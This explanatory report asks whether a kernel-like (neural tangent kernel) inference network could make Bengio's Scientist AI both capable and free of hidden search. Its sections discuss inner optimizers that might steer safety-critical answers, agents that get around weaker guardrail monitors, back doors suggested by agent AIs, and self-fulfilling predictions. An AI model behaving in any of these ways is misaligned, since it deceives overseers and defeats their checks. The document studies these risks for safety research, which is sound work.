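# Would a kernel-like inference network be capable enough for Scientist AI?

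## What is Scientist AI's inference network, and what would it have to do?

Scientist AI is a design for an artificial intelligence that predicts and explains events but pursues no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) fear that AI agents, systems that plan and act by themselves, might come to pursue goals nobody chose, and they proposed Scientist AI as an alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The work now continues at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the lead author, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded to develop the design.

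Scientist AI is built around a neural network that answers questions with probabilities. It is called the "inference machine" in the 2025 paper and the "Predictor" in a 2026 follow-up; "inference network" here covers both. Scientist AI's safety depends partly on what happens inside this network, and its usefulness depends on how much the network can work out. A constraint on the network that improves safety may reduce usefulness.

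### Theories, and a network that draws conclusions from them

The 2025 design has two parts. One is a world model, which generates theories, or sets of statements about what causes what, in ordinary or formal language. It keeps multiple theories and weights each by its posterior probability, which is proportional to the theory's initial probability times the probability the theory gives to the observed data. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial probability, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024.

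The inference network then takes a question X, with its context, and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y. Ideally that number is an average over all theories T, weighted by their posterior probabilities given the data D:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T)

The averaging has a safety purpose. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one implies that some action is harmful. Averaging their predictions then gives a substantial probability of harm. A network trained in the usual way could fit the data just as well by relying entirely on the theory that doesn't imply harm.

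Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a model of any substantial size. There are too many theories, and each one requires another sum over everything the question leaves unstated. Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but to say how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, one has to weigh every other cause (snow, sleet, a sprinkler) in all their combinations. Thirty unstated yes-or-no facts give more than a billion combinations, and each further fact doubles the number. Statisticians often approximate such sums by sampling, in which a program moves through the combinations and averages what it finds. That can be slow, and the program can stay near one cluster of good explanations and never reach another.

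Scientist AI would instead use amortized inference. Engineers would train a network once, at great expense, and it would then give approximate posterior probabilities in a single fast pass. Much of the training material would be synthetic, since the world model can produce as many examples as the available computing power allows. The proposed training methods include generative flow networks, which learn to produce candidates in proportion to a given score, and whose training error reaches zero only when the probabilities are right. More computing power should therefore bring the network closer to the correct probabilities. According to the paper, researchers have used these methods to generate theories only in particular domains, and only theories short enough for networks far smaller than today's leading models.

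This division of labour puts most of the difficulty on the inference network. The Scientist AI proposal illustrates this with the game of Go. The rules of Go fit on a page of code and form a complete world model, but computing perfect play is infeasible, and good approximate play takes a large network. Similarly, the equations of physics are short, but deriving a molecule's properties from them takes either a compute-intensive simulation or a large network. A better world model cannot make up for an inference network that fails to derive what the theories imply.

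A weak inference network would also damage the world model. To weigh a theory, the system has to estimate how probable the theory makes the data, and Bengio and colleagues expect to use the inference network for this. If the network can't work out a theory's consequences, it will tend to underestimate how well the theory fits the data, and the system will give the theory less weight. Bengio and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the system would use chemistry where quantum mechanics requires too much computation. But the system could also discount a true theory because its consequences are hard to derive.

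### The 2026 version

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same aim but organizes the system differently. Before training, software rewrites the data to state measurements and proved theorems as facts and to record nearly everything else as a claim made by a particular person. The inference network learns to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, including whether the recorded claims are true. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements for the network to evaluate, much as a proof sketch breaks a conjecture into steps. The Scaffold is ordinary, auditable code that calls the network and decides what to release.

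The Scaffold also applies a guardrail, which blocks an output when the predicted risk of harm is too high. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin, and the network puts the chance at 55%. The system then estimates how much showing the user that figure would raise the chance of harm, compared with showing nothing. Releasing the answer carries a 30% chance of harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

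Under a rule called consequence invariance, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after it is deployed. The network may forecast the effects of its answers, but its developers may not select it for having good effects, or even for making the world easier to predict.

The inference network has to do more in the new arrangement. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a plain-language overview from LawZero, calls the two learned parts the "estimator" and the "generator", and describes the generator as drawing out pieces of a causal model that were only implicit in the estimator. So the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have to hold much of the knowledge of how the world works as well as the skill of reasoning from it. Bengio and colleagues also maintain that a network close to its training target would keep enough information to reproduce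 the next-word predictions of a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots. They treat this as an engineering requirement and have not yet tested it. The requirement is demanding, and it applies to any restricted kind of network that might replace the Predictor.

### Search, goals and agency

Bengio and his co-authors say an AI becomes dangerous as an agent only when it combines intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions a system can take to change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have none. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that brings about the preferred one. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing.

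All three come in degrees. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposed measuring a system's agency by how unlikely it would be to succeed if it acted at random. For example, if one Go move in a hundred is good enough and a player has to find about a hundred of them to win, random play wins with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰, so winning reliably indicates a great deal of agency.

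Scientist AI is supposed to be intelligent but have no goals and very few affordances. Its only action is to output a probability, and since each proper question has one correct probability, it has no choice about what to output. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues held that removing any one of intelligence, goals or affordances would be enough to deal with most kinds of loss of control. A year later Fornasiere and colleagues wrote more cautiously that removing one "substantially reduces" the risks.

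Hidden search is a process inside a trained network that generates options, evaluates them and selects among them, though nobody programmed it. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, so it can produce any internal procedure that helps do so, and search is a plausible candidate. The 2025 paper describes reasoning and planning as optimization problems, which involve looking for a good strategy, solution or explanation among a vast number of possibilities. The inference network would face these problems constantly, for example when working out whether a conjecture follows from certain axioms, which mechanism best accounts for a set of measurements, or what a company will do if its rival cuts prices. Trying possibilities and keeping the best is often an efficient way to reach an accurate answer, and a large enough network might learn to do some of this within a single pass.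 The paper mentions chess networks that propose a move immediately, with no programmed search, and describes this as a form of implicit planning.

On the other hand, they argue that the network never has as much computing power as it could use, so any extra task, such as plotting a takeover, would make its predictions worse somewhere else, and training would tend to remove it. This is a reason to doubt only that the network would keep running a search that doesn't improve its predictions. If anything, the pressure for accuracy favours a search that does.

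Much of the argument about Scientist AI depends on distinguishing search, goals and agency. A program that looks for the most likely explanation of a patient's symptoms is searching, but it doesn't have the goal of making the patient recover. A classifier programmed to count one category double has a preference, in the paper's sense of the word, but doesn't search. A language model that has only learned to continue text can become the core of an agent once outside code gives it a goal and carries out its suggestions. So finding search inside the inference network would not by itself show that the network has a goal, let alone that it is an agent.

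A hidden search could still be a problem, because it ranks its options by a criterion that comes from training and is stored in the weights, where nobody can simply read it. If that criterion differs slightly from accuracy, a powerful search will efficiently find answers that satisfy it at the expense of accuracy. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues discussed this possibility, calling such a search an "inner optimizer", a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They cannot fully exclude an optimizer that generally produces coherent explanations but steers the answers that matter for safety. But they argue that this is unlikely, because such networks should be very rare and training does not push towards them.

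### The dilemma

One way to leave less room for hidden search would be to restrict the network to comparing new questions with its training examples. It would score how similar a new question is to each example, using a smooth measure of similarity fixed before training, and return a weighted sum of the examples' answers. Mathematicians call such a measure a kernel, and a network that behaves this way is kernel-like. It has no obvious place for generating options and testing them, but it may be too weak. A new scientific question can resemble old ones on the surface and have a quite different answer, so a system that interpolates between known cases may go wrong when the answer has to be derived.

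The alternative is to let the network learn its own features and algorithms, as modern networks do. It may well then be able to derive the answer, but its developers will not know which algorithms it has learned or whether they include search. The choice may therefore be between a safe but weak network limited to smooth similarity and a strong but opaque one that learns its own algorithms. Both descriptions are empirical claims, and either could be false.

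Only some of this comes from the people behind Scientist AI. They have argued that exact inference is intractable and that a neural network should approximate it, that suitable training can keep the network from having goals, and that inner optimizers, though conceivable, should be rare. They have also responded to the objection that a system without agency would lose out to agents that run experiments and use tools. They say people or the Scaffold's auditable code can act, search the web, query databases or run programs while the inference network stays neutral.

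Bengio and colleagues' plans do not call for a kernel-like network. In 2025 they wanted the network to be as large as the budget allows, and in 2026 they expected to use the same architectures as standard language models. The other half of the dilemma comes from separate literatures: the mathematics of very wide networks, learning theory on what fixed features can and cannot do, benchmark comparisons, and studies that look for search inside trained networks. This report, not Bengio and colleagues, combines that work with the Scientist AI papers.

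### What would count as capable enough

No network is capable or incapable in the abstract. The 2025 paper describes three uses for Scientist AI, and they set very different bars.

Speeding up science is the least demanding of Scientist AI's proposed uses. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system weighs competing theories, proposes the experiments that would best tell them apart, and updates after people run them. To value a candidate experiment, the system repeatedly draws a theory from its posterior, draws an outcome that theory predicts, and estimates how much the outcome would reduce uncertainty among the theories. The inference network therefore needs sensible probabilities for the results of experiments nobody has done, so fitting existing data isn't enough. But it doesn't have to reach a fixed level of capability, because human scientists check the work and the system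 is useful even if it only sometimes picks a better experiment than they would have. Bengio and colleagues think networks specialised in one field might be enough for now, and they cite protein structure prediction as a success that didn't need an agent.

When Scientist AI is used as a guardrail, how capable it must be depends on the AI it guards. The other AI proposes an action, and Scientist AI considers the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action breaks at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. The Scientist AI proposal requires the guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", because a more capable agent could find a way around the check. Each new generation of agents raises the requirement, so a kind of network that stops improving at some level will eventually fall below it. A network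 that is too weak can miss the harm in a plan it cannot follow. It can also fail even if it reports its uncertainty accurately. Bengio recommends not taking an action when the system is unsure whether it is harmful, so a guardrail that is unsure about most of what a strong agent proposes would block most of it, which is safe but would lead people to stop using the guardrail.

For strong general agents, it seems right to plan for the stricter 2025 requirement of equal capability. Guarding a narrow system, such as a medical diagnosis program or a self-driving car, would take less. Fornasiere and colleagues liken their estimator to the limited but trustworthy verifiers of computer science, which can check the work of a far more powerful prover without trusting it. A fairly weak network might be enough if that comparison held for guardrails, but they draw it for Scientist AI's own generator,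 which has to lay out its reasoning for the estimator to examine. An outside agent seeking approval for an action may offer no argument, or a misleading one, and it is seldom possible to prove what an action in the world will lead to.

The last use is to help people design safer advanced AI. Researchers would ask the system whether a superintelligent agent can be made safe and, if so, how. This is probably the most demanding use. The questions are open, no collection of solved cases closely resembles them, and a specialist network for the field would have little to learn from. Trust also matters more here than in the other uses. In the Scientist AI proposal, the reason for not giving the job to an ordinary agent is that it might suggest code with back doors that people cannot detect. A Scientist AI would have to be good enough to say something new on the subject and honest enough for people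 to act on answers they could not fully check.

In the short term, the authors would fine-tune an existing language model, training it further on narrower material, so that it generates explanations and estimates risks as a guardrail. In the long term, they would train the inference network from scratch towards the Bayesian posterior, to avoid both reinforcement learning and the tendency to imitate people. The 2026 paper keeps the long-term plan. The real Predictor is not to start from a pretrained language model, though experiments that do could provide evidence about the approach.

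The choice between a kernel-like network and a freer one arises only in the long-term plan, because a fine-tuned language model keeps the features it learned before and any search that came with them. That choice is still open. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The paper that followed in July offers mathematical and informal arguments and leaves much of the empirical testing to future work.

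## What does a network do when it behaves like a kernel method?

The simplest kernel-like predictor is kernel regression, a statistical method that needs no neural network. Its answer to a new question x is a weighted sum of similarities:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

Here K is the kernel, x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, and a₁ to aₙ are weights. The user chooses K beforehand, so only the weights are learned. Requiring f to give the right answer at every training input produces n linear equations in the n weights. If X is the list of training inputs and y is the list of their answers, then K(X, X) is the table of similarities between every pair of training inputs, and K(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and each of them. Solving the equations gives a = K(X, X)⁻¹y, so the prediction at x is K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y.

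The kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) equals 1 when two inputs coincide and falls smoothly towards 0 as they move apart. With two training examples, (0, 0) and (1, 1), the similarity between the inputs is about 0.607. The coefficients therefore satisfy a₁ + 0.607a₂ = 0 and 0.607a₁ + a₂ = 1, which give a₁ ≈ −0.960 and a₂ ≈ 1.582. At x = 0.5, both similarities are about 0.882, so the prediction is 0.882 × (1.582 − 0.960), or about 0.55. At x = 4, the similarities are about 0.0003 and 0.011, and the prediction is about 0.02.

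If the rule behind the two examples is y = x, the first prediction is nearly right, but the second, which should be 4, is badly wrong. With this kernel, the method interpolates sensibly near its data. Far enough from the data, all the similarities vanish, so the prediction returns to its starting value of zero whatever the examples were.

The same formula has a Bayesian reading, which is part of its appeal for a system like Scientist AI. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with covariances given by a kernel. If the process has mean zero and the two examples are observed without noise, the posterior mean is the kernel regression above. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.17 at x = 0.5 and 1.00 at x = 4, as large as before any data came in, so computing it shows that the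 prediction of 0.02 is unreliable. But this is a posterior over the functions that the chosen kernel makes likely. Bengio and colleagues want a posterior over causal theories, and the two are not guaranteed to agree.

### From a network to a kernel

A neural network computes a function f(x; w), where w is the list of all its weights. Training starts from random weights w₀. If it moves them only a little, calculus gives a good approximation:

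f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) contains one number for each weight, namely how much the output at x would change if that weight changed slightly. The approximation can still be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights. The gradient therefore works as a fixed list of features of x, and training only decides how much each feature counts. Two inputs are similar if the same small changes to the weights move both outputs in the same direction. This similarity is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018:

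K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀)

Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, a set of lecture notes, derives what happens when such a network trains on squared error. In gradient descent, each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error. By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at a rate of −η Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where η is the learning rate (with constants absorbed into it). Every error on a training example pushes the output at x, in proportion to the similarity between the two. If K stays constant throughout, the equation has an exact solution:

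f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηK(X, X)t)) (y − f₀(X))

The network's output at x after training for time t is f_t(x), and f₀(x) is its output before training. The last bracket, y − f₀(X), lists the initial errors on the training examples. I is the identity matrix and exp is the matrix exponential, so the bracket containing them grows from zero to I over a long training run. The network's output is then its initial output plus a kernel regression on the initial errors. Sutherland points out that this matches Gaussian process regression with f₀ as the prior mean.

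The exponential determines the order in which the network learns. In the two-point example, K(X, X) has two characteristic patterns of error. Training corrects the first, in which both outputs are too low, at a rate of 1.607, and the second, in which one is too high and the other too low, at a rate of 0.393. When ηt = 1, the outputs at x = 0 and x = 1 are about 0.24 and 0.56, so the network has learned most of the targets' average but little of the difference between them. When ηt = 10, the outputs are 0.01 and 0.99. A kernel method first learns patterns that vary slowly across similar inputs, and it can take far longer to learn finer distinctions.

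Before training, the outputs of randomly initialized networks also follow a Gaussian process in the limit of infinite width, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). This process generally has a different kernel from the tangent kernel, so training a wide network by gradient descent isn't usually equivalent to sampling from that process's posterior.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, contrasts the tangent kernel with random-feature models, in which the hidden layer keeps its random weights and only the last layer trains. The tangent kernel is richer because it also has features for changes to the hidden weights, but these too are fixed at the start of training. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the tangent-kernel limit "cannot be the crux of deep learning" because nothing that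 happens inside the network during training affects how its output evolves.

Not every such kernel fades with distance, either. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For a very wide network with one layer of them, Sutherland gives the kernel as K(x, x′) = (x · x′)(π − θ)/2π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. Doubling x doubles the kernel. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) states the same scaling for deeper fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. If a network with this kernel starts from an output of zero and trains on (0, 0) and (1, 1), it predicts 4 at x = 4. This is right if the true rule is y = x, but the network would extend the same straight line whatever the rule was. A kernel-like inference network might therefore give extreme answers to unfamiliar questions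 instead of returning to a cautious default.

### What puts a network in the kernel regime

All of this depends on the kernel staying nearly constant, and width is the best-known reason it might. Sutherland proves that for a network with one layer of N smooth units, the gap between the network and its linear approximation is at most a constant times the squared distance the weights have moved, divided by √N. Each unit in a wide network also has to change less, because the output sums contributions from all the units and small changes in each can add up to a large change in the total. *From Approximation to Emergence* outlines the full proofs, which assume that the kernel is stable, show that the weights then move little, and use this small movement and the width to confirm the assumption.

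Whether a wide network behaves like a kernel method also depends on its parameterization, the rules for how its initial weights and learning rate change with width. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Greg Yang and Edward Hu found that under the standard parameterization, an infinitely wide network is in the kernel regime if its learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the width. With a larger learning rate, its outputs blow up after a single step. Yang and Hu also found a different parameterization, µP, under which the features keep changing during training however wide the network is. The scale of the output matters too. If a small change in the weights produces a large change in the output, the network can fit its data while the linear approximation still holds.

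The length of training also matters. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, gets unseen ones right. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites several accounts of this as a delayed move from kernel-like training to feature learning. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 29, as on a clock with 29 hours, and computed its tangent kernel during training. After about 90 passes through the training data, accuracy on unseen sums jumped from 0% to 100%. At the same point, the kernel gained a second group of strong directions, which matched wave patterns in the sums and differences of the two numbers. Checking the kernel only before then would have missed this change. The first group, which matched waves in each number separately,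 was there before training began, so a fixed kernel can contain useful features if the architecture happens to supply them.

The most direct test of whether a network is in the kernel regime is to compare its tangent kernel at the start of training with its tangent kernel after, say, a hundred steps. This takes a lot of compute for large networks, so researchers often look at the hidden layers instead. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt et al., 2025) splits the change in a layer into the part due to its own weights and the part passed on from earlier layers, and checks whether either shrinks as the network gets wider. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang et al., 2025) compares the actual change Δh in a layer with the change Δh_lin that the linear approximation predicts, and calls the layer lazy if the relative gap, |Δh − Δh_lin| / |Δh_lin|,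 goes to zero as the network grows.

These last two tests measure a trend across networks of different sizes. Any single finite network is kernel-like only to some degree, and some of its layers may be lazier than others.

### Where large networks stand

In experiments on simple image classifiers and GPT-style text models, Haas and colleagues found that the hidden layers kept learning as the networks grew wider. Theory had given some reason to expect that ordinary networks would instead become more kernel-like. For the standard parameterization, which most developers use, the theory allowed only learning rates of order 1/n, where n is the network's width, and feature learning disappears at such small learning rates. In the experiments, the best learning rate fell much more slowly with width, often roughly as 1/√n.

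They trace the difference to the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Language models and most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which first converts the network's raw outputs into probabilities. The raw outputs can then grow very large without destabilizing the rest of the network, which allows learning rates that keep the features changing at any width. Squared error, the loss in the kernel formula above, does not allow this. Scientist AI's inference network would also output probabilities, so if engineers train it in the usual way, it will most likely learn features. They would have to make it kernel-like on purpose, for example by freezing its features or keeping the learning rate far below the best value.

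Depth can also make a network lazier. Dey and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with up to 1.9 billion parameters and 179 layers. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and they multiplied that output by L^−α, where L is the number of layers. With α = 0.5, but not with α = 1, each block becomes linear in its own weights as the network gets deeper. At the largest size, in a network of 32 layers, α = 1 needed 11.8% less computation than µP, while α = 0.5 needed 19.6% more. In the 179-layer network, α = 1 needed 34.4% less and α = 0.5 needed 23.7% more. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) repeated the comparison with a different family of training algorithms. Of the three values tested (0, 0.5 and 1), only α = 1 gave steadily lower error as depth increased.

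Some of the gap comes from learning rates, because the best learning rate for a shallow network carried over to deep ones only with α = 1. The networks with α = 0.5 were also only partly lazy, and a network whose features were completely fixed could do much worse. The percentages therefore don't measure the disadvantage of the kernel regime, but they do give developers who want efficient training a reason to move away from lazy layers.

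Large models come closest to the kernel regime during fine-tuning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the weights near their pretrained values and analyses the result as regression with a tangent kernel. The same paper notes that in earlier experiments the approximation sometimes failed even for fine-tuning. More importantly, the kernel is constant only from the start of fine-tuning, and it retains whatever the network learned in pretraining. The safety argument requires a kernel that is fixed before any training.

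### Does the kernel regime have features?

In 2025 St-Arnaud and colleagues challenged the view that networks in the kernel regime learn no features. Yang and Hu had supported that view using word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. In the kernel limit, the embeddings stayed random and were useless for word analogies. St-Arnaud and colleagues objected that this network had one hidden layer and no nonlinear units, so its initial representations of different words had nothing in common, and training could not change that.

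The paper measures how far the last hidden layer moves when ReLU networks with two hidden layers are trained on a sample of text. At a width of 10,000, the largest change in any single unit averaged about 0.10, but the layer as a whole moved 4.9. At a width of 30,000, the figures were 0.14 and 10.6. The paper also proves that the inner product between the layer's responses to two different inputs, which measures how similarly the network represents them, changes during training.

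The experiment is less clear than the proof. In theory, individual units should move less as the width increases, but in the experiment the largest movement increased. The standard theory also predicts movement of the whole layer. If each of n units changes by about 1/√n, the layer moves a distance of about 1, enough to change the output. But the layer's length grows like √n, so the change relative to that length still shrinks toward zero as n grows.

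The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a feature. St-Arnaud and colleagues still use a limiting kernel that is known before training, and that kernel and the data still determine the final output through the closed formula. Training cannot give the network a new measure of similarity, even if the hidden layer changes in a meaningful way. Neither side disputes this, and it is the relevant point for hidden search.

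### Kernels gathered along the training path

Two other results connect trained networks with kernels. In both, training shapes the measure of similarity, so neither result limits what training can build, though both can give the impression that all networks are kernel-like.

One is a theorem from Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. The equation for how the output at x changes during training holds for any network, as long as one recomputes the tangent kernel from the current weights at every moment. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

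f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢ(x) K_path(x, xᵢ)

where K_path(x, xᵢ) is the tangent kernel between x and xᵢ summed along the path that the weights took. Domingos concluded that deep networks in effect memorize their examples and compare new cases with them, and that this casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations.

The conclusion doesn't follow because, as Domingos himself remarks, the coefficients aᵢ depend on x, whereas in kernel regression they are constants. If the coefficients can vary with x, almost any function can be written in this form. For example, with a single training example x₁ whose similarity to x is never zero, setting a₁(x) to (g(x) − f₀(x))/K_path(x, x₁) reproduces any function g. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, make a narrower claim, that the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel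 machine. They also extend the theorem to training in finite steps, with an error that grows with the squares of the step sizes.

In experiments by Courtois and colleagues, networks solved simple tasks perfectly. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on cases too unlike the training examples. The researchers see this as the limit one would expect of a kernel machine, which seems to favour Domingos. But the theorem applies equally to the tasks the networks solved, so it can't explain the failure by itself.

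Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, repaired much of the mathematics. They derived an exact formula, with coefficients that don't depend on x, for a classifier trained in finite steps from a constant initial output. The formula is generally a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. It reduces to a single kernel machine if the gradient of the loss with respect to the output stays the same throughout training. They show that this holds for cross-entropy when the outputs are log-probabilities. In a small example with three classes, the resulting classifier was highly confident in regions far from any training point.

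Even the exact version needs the gradients from every step of training, so nobody can write the kernel down until training is finished. Suppose that halfway through training, a network learns an internal procedure that tries out chess moves and compares them. From then on, its gradients would depend on that procedure, and so would the path kernel, which means the network would satisfy the theorem while still containing a search.

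### Kernel regression inside a prompt

Language models can often do a new task when the prompt contains a few solved examples, although none of their weights change. This is in-context learning, and part of it resembles a kernel method. In a transformer, the operation called attention scores each earlier position in the text by its relevance to the current one and averages information from those positions, using the scores as weights. Applied to examples xᵢ with answers yᵢ, this gives

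ŷ = Σ yᵢK(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Statisticians call this the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives the kernel for standard attention as exp(q · k/√d), where q and k are lists of d numbers that the model computes for the current position and an earlier one.

Unlike kernel regression, this estimator solves no equations. With the kernel and the two points from the worked example, it gives 0.38 at x = 0, so it doesn't reproduce its data. At x = 4 it gives 0.97, close to the nearest example's answer, whereas kernel regression gave 0.02.

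Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, tested the comparison on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which had to label sentences as positive or negative. They averaged the example labels using the attention weights from individual attention heads (the units that each compute one such average). The best heads reproduced up to 89.2% of the model's answers and matched the true labels up to 86.4% of the time. The model itself was right about 90% of the time, so a predictor with 86.4% accuracy would agree with it on about 79% of cases even if their errors were unrelated. The match is therefore real but less striking than it looks, especially as these are the best results among many heads. Han and colleagues also say that their account cannot explain why the order of the examples matters, or why models perform well when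 the example labels are random.

The network learns its similarity scores in training. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on families of regression problems in which only a few directions of the input mattered. The attention scores came to resemble the best kernel for each family, which ignores the irrelevant directions. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compare two designs. One applies a fixed nonlinear transformation before attention, and the other applies a learned one after it. The fixed design can do better on tasks it was trained on, if those tasks are few and training data is plentiful. But it needs far longer prompts to learn the more complicated parts of a function.

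In a full language model, many learned layers come before the attention step that averages the examples. Pretraining can shape those layers to do any computation that helps determine which examples are relevant, possibly including a search.

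## Would a kernel-like network be less prone to hidden search?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made an influential argument that training can produce hidden search. They call any system that runs such a search an optimizer. They expected hidden search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so they offered theoretical reasons instead of examples.

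Part of their argument concerns how much selection a task requires. Each bit of selection halves the set of candidate strategies, and a good result takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply those bits in advance by tuning the network, or the network can supply them by searching when a case arrives. Suppose training has P bits to spend, there are N kinds of case that each need a different strategy, and a search that supplies x bits per case costs f(x) bits to build. Each case then receives

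(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a search that supplies 10 bits uses up 500 of it. With 10 kinds of case, tuning alone gives each kind 100 bits, while building the search gives each 60. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone gives each kind 1 bit, while building the search gives each 10.5. In this toy model, building the search gives each kind more bits than tuning alone once there are more than 50 kinds.

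The rest of the argument is about compression. Training generally favours simple networks over complicated ones that do equally well, partly because a network of a given size can store only a limited amount of information. A procedure for solving any maze takes up less space than a list of every turn in a long one. Under enough pressure for simplicity, training might find the general procedure even if it uses only one maze.

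An inference network for Scientist AI would be under a lot of this pressure, because its questions would come from every field and few would repeat. It would also have to predict people, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to reason about how people pursue goals could reuse that machinery for its own searches. But they also expect search to be less likely when running time is limited and more likely when the network has memory. A single pass through a network is short, and Bengio and colleagues' Predictor keeps no memory between queries. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search procedure may not improve its predictions.

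*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more hopeful about prediction. It describes predictive models as the easiest case its authors know of for keeping a network's internal objective in line with the training objective, because prediction is such a simple objective. This argument concerns what a search would aim at and doesn't address whether one would form.

### What fixed features rule out

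The compression argument assumes that training selects among different procedures. In the kernel regime, training only adjusts the coefficients of a fixed list of features, so every network it can produce runs the same procedure of computing those features and taking their weighted sum. Training cannot build one part that generates options and another that evaluates them. Any search in the trained network must already have been in the features before training began.

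Hubinger and colleagues similarly write that, in the extreme case, a model that learns a separate answer for every input "will never be a mesa-optimizer", their term for a trained system that runs a search of its own. Such a model is a lookup table, and a kernel-like network is a smoothed version of one. If the network's kernel were extremely narrow, each training example would affect only the answer to the question in that example.

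The kernel regime still favours simplicity, but a different kind. Among the coefficients that fit the data, gradient descent finds the ones closest to their starting values. This favours functions that follow the kernel's strongest patterns, regardless of how long a program for them would be. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, gives the example of the parity function, which determines whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A very short program can compute it, but it is hard for neural networks to learn. So in the kernel regime, gradient descent does not favour a search just because it is a compact way to produce good answers.

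Engineers can also trace each prediction to the training examples. In kernel regression, the prediction is a sum of the training answers, each multiplied by an influence that depends only on the inputs. In the earlier example with training points at 0 and 1, both points have an influence of 0.55 on the prediction at 0.5, so raising the answer at 1 by one unit would raise that prediction by 0.55. If a kernel-like inference network rated a dangerous procedure as safe, its developers could in principle list the records responsible. With billions of records, the list might consist of millions of tiny contributions and explain very little, though the similarity score would still be the only step between the examples and the answer.

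The weakest step is the claim that the features contain no search at the start. A random network of ordinary size is very unlikely to contain a search, but kernel theory is exact only for infinitely wide networks. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) argues that the fixed features of such a network contain an infinite variety of structure, and that the final layer only has to turn parts of the feature vector up or down to produce any behaviour the earlier layers could have learned. If so, the features of an infinitely wide network always include a search.

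Training would still have trouble using a hidden search. Each structure contributes to the kernel in proportion to how common it is at initialization. If a structure makes up a fraction p of the features, relying on it alone requires coefficients whose squares add up to about 1/p. For a structure as rare as one in 2¹⁰⁰, kernel regression would fit the data in almost any other way first. This makes it very hard for training to pick out a search, but it doesn't prove that the network contains none.

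### Consequence invariance and the 2026 safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues argue instead that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network, however the network computes its answers. Their argument relies on consequence invariance, the rule that training never rewards a prediction for its effects after deployment.

LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and must predict the World Cup. He can make his prediction come true by saying Brazil will lose and then losing on purpose. Consequence invariance removes the reward for doing this. It even rules out choosing between saved versions of the network by how accurate they were in use. Developers can still add later observations to the data for a future run, as ordinary records.

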